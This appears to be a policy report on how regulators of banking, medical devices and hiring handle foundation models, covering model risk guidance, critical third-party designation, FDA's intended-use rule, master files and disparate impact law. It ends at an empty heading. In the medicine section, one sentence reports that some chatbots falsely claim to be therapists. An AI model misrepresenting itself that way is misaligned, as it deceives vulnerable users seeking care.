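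A 2008 GAO audit counted six known unauthorised releases of engineered crops into food, animal feed or crops grown for either. It found no evidence of harm to health, though some releases had cost farmers export sales. The three agencies that regulate these crops coordinated routinely on approvals but had no joint programme to monitor the crops after they reached the market. The audit can't show whether a single agency would have done better, because no comparable country regulated the same crops under both arrangements.

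The agencies have also disagreed over the boundary. In January 2021 the agriculture secretary announced a memorandum that would give his department most of the oversight of gene-edited farm animals. An official of the health department, FDA's parent, signed it, but FDA's commissioner publicly opposed it and FDA continued to regulate these animals. The memorandum was of little use because FDA rejected it and nobody else could enforce it.

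### A forum without powers

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum began in July 2020 with the competition, data protection and communications regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in April 2021. A small central team runs a joint work plan. The members research new technology together, compare how they interpret their laws and sometimes issue joint statements, for example on how online platforms can protect children without collecting too much data about them.

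The forum is voluntary and can't make rules, settle disputes between members or give them legal permission to exchange confidential information. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended putting it on a statutory footing, with duties on regulators to cooperate and a way to resolve conflicts, but the government left it voluntary. A 2024 law does require the competition authority to consult the other regulators before it uses certain powers over large technology companies in ways that could hinder those regulators' work.

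From April 2024 the forum ran a one-year pilot in which a business could ask several regulators a question at once. For instance, a company with an AI product that used personal data to recommend investments could get a joint answer from the data protection and financial regulators. The advice was free and informal, and it didn't bind the regulators. Small companies didn't have to work out which regulator to ask, and the regulators could see where their rules confused people. The forum's published record consists mainly of papers, events and case studies, which don't measure whether firms now face fewer conflicting demands. The forum is also less useful for foundation models because neither the medicines regulator nor the equality regulator is a member.

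### Merge the agencies or keep the overlap?

The case for merging regulators is strongest in American banking. In 1981 GAO's *The Federal Structure for Examining Financial Institutions Can Be Improved* called the Examination Council "a giant step" but questioned whether each agency needed its own national network of examiners. The agencies still have separate examiners, and GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2016) found that they could reach different conclusions about whether a bank was sound and had trouble spotting trends across banks. It suggested that Congress consider reducing the number of agencies. By February 2026 Congress had acted on only part of this advice and had not merged any banking agencies in response.

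Having separate agencies also lets firms choose their regulator, which can lead agencies to compete by being lenient. In 2002 one agency head told the inspectors general that this problem was hypothetical. In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. An official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Countrywide's managers had expected lighter supervision there. Two other large lenders under that office, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, collapsed in 2008. Congress's 2010 reform abolished the office and divided its work among the remaining banking agencies.

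Defenders of separate agencies argue that each brings something different. In Freeman and Rossi's example, the Justice Department and the FTC both enforce competition law, but the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, while the FTC mostly seeks orders about future conduct. A second agency can also catch what another misses. In the rotating bank examinations, for example, federal examiners lowered ratings that state examiners had left unchanged. CU Times (2016) reported that the credit union regulator opposed GAO's suggestion of further structural change. The regulator may be right that credit unions need specialist supervision, but it would also be a likely candidate for a merger.

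From 1997, Britain merged its financial regulators into one Financial Services Authority rather than keep them separate. The authority's internal auditors found that it had failed to properly supervise Northern Rock, a bank that ran out of money in 2007. Parliament split the authority in two in 2013. One failure doesn't prove that separate regulators would have done better, and American ones failed in the same crisis. The case fits GAO's earlier conclusion that structure can help or hinder regulators, but that they also need the right people, tools and procedures.

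The two sides are partly arguing about different situations. The five agencies in the Examination Council did much the same job for similar institutions, so many of the differences between them were inconsistencies, and a merger would lose little expertise. The three biotechnology agencies ask different questions about one product, and a merged body would still need separate experts on pests, pesticides and food. Regulators of lending, medicine and hiring are in the same position as the biotechnology agencies when they deal with foundation models. This counts against merging them, but not against adding an AI regulator to examine the model itself.

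Separate agencies still need someone to break a deadlock. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 partly to do this for financial regulators. The council can help settle disputes over jurisdiction and place particular firms under closer supervision. For a risk that no single firm creates, it can recommend action but not compel it. In 2016 GAO asked Congress to consider closing this gap, but ten years later no one had introduced a bill to do so.

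## Foundation models in finance

A bank that gives a loan file to a foundation model gets back something new, such as a summary or a recommendation, which may be wrong, whereas it expects a cloud provider to return the same file. Vetting the supplier, as banks do with cloud companies, therefore deals with only part of the risk. Supervisors also expect a bank to check the model itself, a practice called model risk management.

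### How a bank checks a model

American supervisors set out this practice in 2011, a few years after banks had lost heavily on mortgage investments that their models treated as safe. Take a model that estimates how likely each borrower is to default. The bank would do four things:

1. Document it. The people who build the model record its data, assumptions and known limits, so that others can understand it after they leave.
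2. Validate it. Staff who did not build the model ask whether its method makes sense, and test it on loans that the builders did not use.
3. Monitor it. If the model predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default, staff should later count about 300 defaults. A count of 400 is far more than chance would explain, so they would look for a change in the borrowers, the economy or the model.
4. Control it. Managers keep a list of the bank's models and can restrict or withdraw one that performs badly.

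The 2011 guidance also applied to models that banks bought from vendors, with some allowance for trade secrets. A bank that could not see a vendor's code was supposed to ask for the vendor's test results and do more testing of its own. This works adequately for a credit score, which has one purpose and a known scale and can be compared with actual defaults.

A foundation model is harder to check. Its developer didn't train it for a particular task, so a bank can learn little from the developer's test results about how well it reads a self-employed applicant's accounts. The bank usually can't examine the training data. If the model drafts a memo for a loan officer, the bank can't use default rates to check whether the memo was right.

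The developer may also change the model after a bank has tested it. Suppose a bank checks a model's summaries of 500 loan files and finds mistakes in 10, or 2%. The developer then releases a version that makes mistakes in 3%. Another 500 files would contain about 15 mistakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, the bank would need about 3,800 files for each version. At ten minutes a file, checking one version would take one person nearly four months. The bank can repeat the test with little staff time if it keeps a set of files with the correct answers, but only for tasks a computer can mark, such as copying figures from a payslip.

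Developers usually let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while and announce in advance when they will retire it. This gives a bank some time to prepare, but the developer sets the timetable, and a bank that buys through a software vendor may not know which version it is using. A fixed version also does not guarantee the same quality of answers. Anthropic reported that three faults in its systems made some of its models' answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour, although the model itself had not changed. The company took weeks to distinguish the faults from ordinary variation in the answers, and a bank with far fewer requests would probably have taken longer.

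### The American exclusion

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves out generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI takes actions, such as sending a payment, with limited human involvement. Most uses of foundation models in a bank fall into one or both categories.

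Oddly, the exclusion means that the guidance still covers a bank's own statistical model for credit scoring, which its staff understand fairly well, but not the model it rents from a developer, which they understand much less.

The agencies had some grounds for this. They define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a drafted memo hardly fits that description. Detailed tests for this year's systems might also be useless for next year's. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, argues that the speed of change is the most likely explanation and that banks still have to manage the risk. But the guidance consists of principles, and a principle such as "have someone independent test it before use" does not go out of date quickly. The agencies could have kept the principles without specifying methods.

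Including these systems would not have forced banks to do much, however. The new guidance is unenforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC says supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes a slightly narrower promise, that failure to follow the guidance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Examiners can therefore still object if poor control of a model makes a bank unsafe.

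Banks still have other duties when they use foundation models. They should use their existing risk management and governance practices to choose controls for tools outside the guidance's scope, according to a footnote to the guidance quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. The 2023 guidance on suppliers remains in place until the agencies finish replacing it. Binding information security standards also cover AI systems. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons, whatever tool it used. A bank that can't find out why a foundation model recommended a refusal would struggle to comply.

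In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". More than seven months later, they do not appear to have issued it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion piece, complains that bankers have to answer many questions about AI themselves.

### Examiners' questions

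By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for the systems that the April guidance had excluded. The OCC calls these systems "Super Intelligence", a term that a recent presidential order substitutes for "artificial intelligence". The framework covers sixteen areas, including testing, human oversight, performance monitoring and suppliers. Under it, examiners look at the consequences of a failure instead of the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple agent that can start payments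 may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

This is a sensible way to deal with fast-changing technology, because the consequences of a wrong payment are much the same whichever model made it. It also weakens the case for the April exclusion, since the OCC wrote useful general advice on the same systems within seven months. But the framework is for the OCC's examiners, so it does not cover banks under the other two agencies, and it sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It also can't give examiners information that the bank doesn't have. If a developer won't explain a change to its model, the examiner can only ask the bank how it responded.

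*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers in September, which examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many of the small ones to which the April guidance generally does not apply. Two sets of questions are better than none, but federal and state examiners have rated the same banks differently even when using the same scale, and for AI they are starting from different documents.

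State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that they gave this warning in September and contrasts their request with the agencies' decision to exclude agentic AI from their guidance. Congress could do what the agencies can't do through guidance, such as require banks to test these systems and developers to supply the information needed for testing. However, Congress changes laws much more slowly than agencies revise guidance, so the worry about rapid change is a stronger objection to a detailed statute than it was to a few general principles.

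### What British firms know about their suppliers' models

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles cover any technology, including generative AI. Since May 2024 the regulator has applied them to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. A bank that buys a model is supposed to satisfy itself that the model meets the standards the bank sets for its own models.

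The best evidence on whether firms can do this comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority. It drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, sets some of the results beside those of the earlier surveys:

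| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party systems, as a share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems, as a share of all AI systems | Not given | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party systems, as a share of high-materiality systems | Not given | 35% | 53% |

The number of high-materiality systems, those that firms themselves rate as most important, has grown, but their share of the total has fallen because firms now report many more minor uses. The figures imply that in 2026 firms rated about 9.5% of third-party systems as high-materiality, against about 5.4% of in-house ones. In 2024 the rates were roughly 17% and 16%. Firms seem to be relying on third parties for more of their important work, although the regulators caution that the surveys covered different firms and asked different questions.

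Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, against 77% for systems they had developed themselves. Instead, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Electrical inspectors also rely on tests done by others, but the testing laboratory must be independent of the manufacturer, whereas AI vendors often vouch for their own products.

When the survey asked firms about governance problems, the most common answer, given by 54%, was the difficulty of applying model risk principles to vendors' models. This suggests that bringing generative AI within the rules, as Britain has done, doesn't by itself enable banks to comply with them.

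The survey relied on firms' ratings of their own knowledge, and the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of all systems reported. Third-party AI also includes older products, such as fraud detection software, so the figures do not isolate foundation models. But generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems, while foundation models made up 17% of uses in the 2024 survey (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024). Generative AI and foundation models are not identical categories, but the difference in wording is too small to explain the growth.

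### Should AI developers be critical third parties?

If thousands of firms can't examine a developer, an authority could do it for them. The UK Treasury can already designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers that the sector depends on. It also asked for AI-specific stress tests and clearer guidance for firms. The committee concluded that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", according to Maddock-Jones's *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*.

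In Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability objected to the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and replied that it was acting proactively. According to regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (2026), a letter to ministers on the same day explained that the Bank would do this by building on its existing model risk principles, meeting regularly with industry, and working with foreign authorities on concentration, cybersecurity and the spread of trouble between firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury agreed with the committee that safe adoption offered significant opportunities and also carried risks.

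The authorities have since done part of what the committee wanted. In July the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, which Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) connects with the MPs' criticism. In October the FCA added examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury made its first four designations in July, all of them big cloud companies, and has not yet designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

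Designating the cloud companies already covers some foundation models indirectly, because Google develops its own and Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other developers' models through their clouds. An outage at one of those services could therefore fall within the regime. The designations don't cover models that a bank buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The dispute over going further is mainly about whether losing one developer for a few days could threaten the financial system. That seems unlikely at present. Although 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. Most staff would work more slowly without the model, but payments would continue.

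Firms may also be able to switch developers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI, 57% Google, 35% Anthropic and 15% DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which works out to an average of almost two of the four per respondent. A bank can often send the same request to a different model, which is easier than moving its core systems to another cloud. But it would have to validate the replacement for each task, and a firm that uses one developer for coding and another for customer emails has not prepared a substitute for either.

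Reliance is growing quickly. In the UK survey, 40% of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. Designation has been slow by comparison, with the first coming three years after Parliament passed the law. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has warned that when many firms share providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

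Based on the 2026 figures, a specialist AI developer probably does not meet the UK test yet, but officials should be able to tell when one is close. From March 2027, British firms must report their important suppliers, so officials will see how many firms name an AI developer and for what work. EU supervisors can already look this up in firms' registers of technology contracts. A developer would pass the first, numerical stage of the EU's test if it supported critical or important work at enough firms, but widespread use for minor tasks would not count. Business Quarter reported this year that European regulators are also considering direct supervision of AI.

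### Outages and wrong answers

Designating a supplier would help with some failures of a shared model but do little about others, because UK oversight of designated suppliers covers only the resilience of their services. Resilience here means that services keep running or recover quickly, and that data stay secure. The rules also require suppliers to manage changes to their systems, which could matter for new versions of a model.

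| What goes wrong at the developer | What designation would add |
|---|---|
| The model is unavailable for two days | Tests of recovery plans beforehand, and prompt reports to banks and regulators |
| An intruder steals customers' data | Security requirements and incident reports |
| The developer withdraws a version at short notice | Some protection, through rules on managing changes and ending services |
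| A new version misreads the income of self-employed applicants | Little, unless the error disrupts the service |
| The model recommends refusing more applicants from one ethnic group | Nothing |

In the last two cases the model answers every request on time, so a regulator that measured only availability would find no problem. Consumer protection and equality law in Britain, and fair lending law in the United States, still hold each bank responsible for what it does with the answers. This gives the bank a reason to check them, but it doesn't give the bank access to the developer. Lenders that use the same model each have to find the same fault separately.

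But extending the regime to accuracy would be difficult. A regulator can define an outage without knowing what a bank uses the model for, but it can't define a wrong answer that way, because an error that is harmless in a marketing email could be serious in a mortgage decision. The financial authorities could ask a developer to give notice of changes, disclose known weaknesses and investigate faults that several banks report, without themselves certifying that the model is accurate. Those duties would help banks do their own validation, but the present UK regime covers them only where they affect resilience.

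## Foundation models in medicine

Financial regulators leave each bank to check whether a foundation model gives accurate answers. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks some products itself before companies may sell them. Whether it checks a product depends mainly on what the company offers it for, much less on the technology inside.

### The intended-use rule

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains. The FDA infers this intent mostly from what the company claims in labels and advertising, though it can consider other evidence. It does not usually regulate software for scheduling, billing or general wellness.

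The same model can therefore need no review in one product and need authorisation in another. A developer can offer a general chatbot that will discuss any subject, including chest pain, without FDA review. A start-up that builds the same model into an app and advertises it as a way to tell whether chest pain is a heart attack needs FDA's authorisation, even if the two products give identical answers. When OpenAI opened a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

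This rule spares FDA from reviewing every encyclopedia and search engine, but it works poorly when people rely on a general product for medical advice. An ethics researcher told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, and that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive.

Companies also design products to stay outside the rule. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device firms, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users wellness advice based on their readings. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to FDA.

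### Software that advises doctors

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including patient records and administrative systems. It also removed some clinical decision support software, which helps a health professional choose a diagnosis or treatment. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
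2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, so an app for patients fails.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

It is hard to judge whether a foundation model meets the last condition, because it can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A tool that shows the doctor the relevant passage of a guideline is easier to check.

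In its 2022 guidance, FDA read the conditions strictly. Software that offered a doctor several options could qualify, but software that gave one specific recommendation generally could not. As of January 2026, FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

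Penicillin is the only recommended treatment for syphilis in pregnancy. Under the old reading, a tool that recommended only penicillin would have counted as a device, and its maker could have avoided review by listing a worse alternative. The new policy removes that incentive, but the vendor now judges whether only one option is appropriate, usually without FDA seeing the product. A vendor can make that judgment for a tool that covers ten conditions, but can hardly do so in advance for a foundation model that answers questions about all of medicine.

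The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes this change and a looser policy on wellness products as somewhat deregulatory. Apps that advise patients about disease remain devices.

### Has FDA authorised a device with a large language model?

Reports from 2026 conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. In June the Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 authorised devices with some form of AI and found no sign of a generative one. In September a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the total had passed 1,500 and still included none. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that on 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc, and that the product uses a large language model. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies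 through FDA review.

The accounts may differ because they classify the product differently. Innolitics says the language model in UpDoc's device talks to the patient, while a fixed protocol determines the medical decision. FDA may not count that as a generative AI device. Its public list of AI devices doesn't show whether it does, because the list identifies each product mainly by name, company, date and medical specialty. In 2025 FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models.

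Foundation models don't have to generate text. Aidoc, a medical imaging company, announced in 2025 that FDA had cleared its tool for flagging scans with rib fractures. The tool runs on a foundation model that Aidoc built for medical images. FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to several generative products, including two that draft radiology reports. Companies with this status get closer help from reviewers, but it doesn't allow them to sell the product.

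### Master files

FDA already has a way to review an ingredient that many companies buy from one supplier. Morrison Foerster (2026) gives the example of a gel capsule. The drug company has to satisfy FDA about the capsule, but the capsule maker doesn't want its customers to know the recipe. It can use a master file, a confidential file that a supplier lodges with a regulator so that its customers can refer to it in their own applications:

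1. The capsule maker sends FDA the ingredients and manufacturing method.
2. It gives each customer a letter that lets FDA consult the file for that customer's application.
3. FDA's reviewers read the file when an application refers to it. If they find a problem, they explain it to the capsule maker, and tell the customer only that a problem exists.
4. The capsule maker must notify these customers when it changes the file.

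Several drug companies can rely on the same master file without seeing it. FDA never approves the file itself, because a capsule that suits a cough remedy may dissolve too early for another drug. Device makers can also use master files, such as one for the silicone in an implant, but the device regulations have no rule matching the fourth step.

Master files did not prevent the valsartan recalls of 2018. The Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai supplied valsartan, a blood pressure drug, to several tablet makers. Around 2012 it adopted a new manufacturing process that left traces of a probable carcinogen in the drug. A customer noticed an unexplained signal in a laboratory test in June 2018, and three companies recalled tablets in the United States the next month. FDA estimated that one extra case of cancer might result if 8,000 people took the highest dose daily for four years. It later acknowledged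 that neither regulators nor the industry had fully understood that the process could create the impurity, so they did not know to look for it even if the supplier's file described the new method.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. It sets no policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy may be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on other kinds of AI in 2019, and the main guidance took years to follow.

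FDA's main idea is to evaluate the finished device, including its instructions, data sources and safety filters, rather than the foundation model alone. A device maker could not submit only the developer's test results.

How much evidence FDA wanted would depend on two things: how independently the device acts, and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. Innolitics reports some of FDA's examples:

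| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tells someone what to do | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts without a clinician | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating of an answer that otherwise tells the patient what to do. FDA would also count unnecessary hospital visits as harm. If it did not, a device could score perfectly by sending everyone to the emergency department.

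Business groups like the idea but worry about how FDA would apply it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which speaks for device makers and foundation model developers, among others, asks for objective criteria and worked examples because two companies might rate similar devices differently. The Chamber also fears that a small difference in rating could bring much heavier requirements, which would tempt companies to design devices to avoid them. Covington raises a more basic problem, that the framework does not help a company decide whether its software is a device at all.

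### Examining a device like a doctor

A device that accepts any question can receive far more inputs than anyone can test. FDA therefore borrows from medical training, where examiners test a sample of a student's skills and the new doctor then works under supervision.

A device would first undergo standardised tests, chosen from ten areas according to its use and risk. The areas include recognising emergencies, staying within its intended role, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and working equally well for patients who speak different dialects. The manufacturer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the device on old patient records, or on live cases without letting its answers affect care. Only some devices would need a full clinical study.

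FDA recognises that publicly available tests are flawed because a model may have seen the questions during training. Reviewers also have no agreed standard for medical conversation, whereas a pump maker can declare that its product meets IEC 60601, the electrical safety standard. FDA is considering whether independent bodies could maintain test sets and run some of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). These bodies would have a role similar to that of electrical testing laboratories, with the same potential conflict of interest.

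The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability that a model may not have. It would rather test each task the device is supposed to perform. The objection has some force. An examiner can assume that a student who passes a hard cardiology exam can read a dosage label, but a model may do the first and fail the second. Still, FDA's ten areas are fairly specific, so the two sides may be closer than their language suggests. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that the new terms may add little because manufacturers already have to verify and validate their devices, and that FDA has not discussed how manufacturers should write the requirements against which they test. States license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question FDA's authority over devices that can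 do a doctor's job.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly favours this because studies before launch are expensive and cover only one version of a product. Lenz notes that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. FDA is already trying a version of this approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets some companies collect data on real patients without prior authorisation. One of these companies, Limbic, provides therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

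The trade makes most sense for rare errors. Suppose a device wrongly reassures a patient in danger once in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss the problem about nine times in ten. If the device holds 50,000 conversations a month, it will make the mistake about five times. But if doctors review a random 500 of those conversations, they have only about a 5% chance of seeing one of the mistakes that month. Random checks won't find such an error quickly, so the manufacturer also needs reports from patients and hospitals.

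People disagree about who should do this work. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' and hospitals' groups want the companies that make the tools to answer for their safety and performance, because those companies are best placed to evaluate them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said "that's not always happening". Owens thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

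The device industry has generally argued that FDA's current powers are enough. AdvaMed, its main lobby group, said so in an earlier consultation, while the American College of Radiology thought FDA's procedures needed updating (Al-Faruque 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The campaign group Public Citizen asked for stricter requirements. Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

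### A master file for a foundation model

FDA suggests that model developers could submit a "Foundation Model Device Master File". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments about updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. As with the gel capsule, FDA would not approve the model, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

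The file would be voluntary, and FDA asks how to make it useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer can refuse to file and lose very little because it also sells to banks, recruiters and software firms, whereas a capsule maker that refuses may lose most of its customers. Device makers might still get developers to file if several competing models were good enough and only some had files.

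### One update under three devices

Suppose three manufacturers sell authorised devices built on Company A's model. One drafts chest X-ray reports for radiologists to correct. Another phones heart patients at home and tells them when to go to hospital. The last proposes insulin doses for a nurse to approve. Company A now replaces version 4 of the model with version 5. Current FDA rules divide the work like this:

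| | Company A | Each manufacturer | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | No duty to FDA; must tell customers only if a contract says so | Must control its suppliers and track its own device | No specific duty |
| Test it | No duty | Must test version 5 in its own device | No duty to FDA |
| Report harm | No duty | Must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to FDA, usually within 30 days | Must report deaths to FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer within 10 working days |

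FDA's quality rules apply to device manufacturers, not to companies that only make components. The rules incorporate by reference the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to get suppliers' written agreement, where applicable, to notify them of changes. A small manufacturer may not be able to get that agreement from a large AI developer. Either way, it can rerun its tests every night to detect unannounced changes, an idea Innolitics put to FDA in 2024.

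Say that version 5 scores higher on medical exams but tends to be more reassuring. The phone agent's maker has 400 test calls in which the patient needs emergency care. The agent missed 8 with version 4 and misses 20 with version 5. The X-ray tool improves and the insulin tool performs as before, so their manufacturers have no reason to raise an alarm.

A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, in which FDA agrees in advance to certain changes and the tests they must pass. The phone agent's plan might allow a new model version if the agent misses no more than 12 of the 400 calls. Version 5 fails, so the manufacturer must stay on version 4. When Company A withdraws version 4, the manufacturer must correct the agent, perhaps with fixed rules for certain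 symptoms, or switch it off. FDA is considering how much of this it should authorise itself. The options range from notes in the manufacturer's records to FDA approval before each change.

If the maker had no such test, the first sign of trouble might be a death at home. The family has no duty to report it, and the hospital may not know about the phone call. Even a report that reaches FDA may identify the phone agent but not the model. FDA receives reports on all three devices, so it could connect their faults if it knew they shared a model. References to the same master file would show that they do.

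Version 5 also answers people who ask Company A's general chatbot about chest pain. Nobody has to test those answers for the FDA or report any harm they cause, because Company A does not offer the chatbot as a medical product.

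## Foundation models in hiring

A software company can sell American employers a CV-screening tool without getting a regulator's approval, which the FDA requires for many medical devices, and without routine visits from examiners, which banks receive. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, mostly waits for complaints. It can then investigate, negotiate a settlement or sue a private employer.

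The EEOC's first settlement over automated hiring shows how much can depend on one alert applicant. iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China, agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. The EEOC had alleged that the company's software automatically rejected more than 200 applicants because they were women aged 55 or over or men aged 60 or over. One applicant had applied twice, changing only the date of birth, and got an interview only with the younger age. That test works on a fixed rule, but a foundation model that scores older applicants slightly lower on average might pass it, and the pattern would show up only across thousands of results.

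Lawsuits are rare too, even though more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Experts suggest that many applicants don't know about the software, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

### Neutral rules with unequal results

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and separate laws cover age and disability. Employers can break these laws through deliberate discrimination or through disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in a case against Duke Power, which required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement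 had much to do with the work, and both disproportionately excluded Black candidates. The Court held that an employer could be liable even if it had not intended to discriminate.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, lists the three steps of a case:

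1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Suppose a screening tool passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants (30%) and 210 of 1,000 Black applicants (21%). The second rate is 70% of the first. Under guidelines that four federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978, a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The employer would then need evidence that the tool's scores relate to job performance. The vendor can't add points for Black applicants, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting test scores by race.

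This approach suits shared software because nobody has to prove a motive. An employer that rents a screening tool and the vendor's engineers may both be unaware that it ranks one group lower.

### Federal policy since 2025

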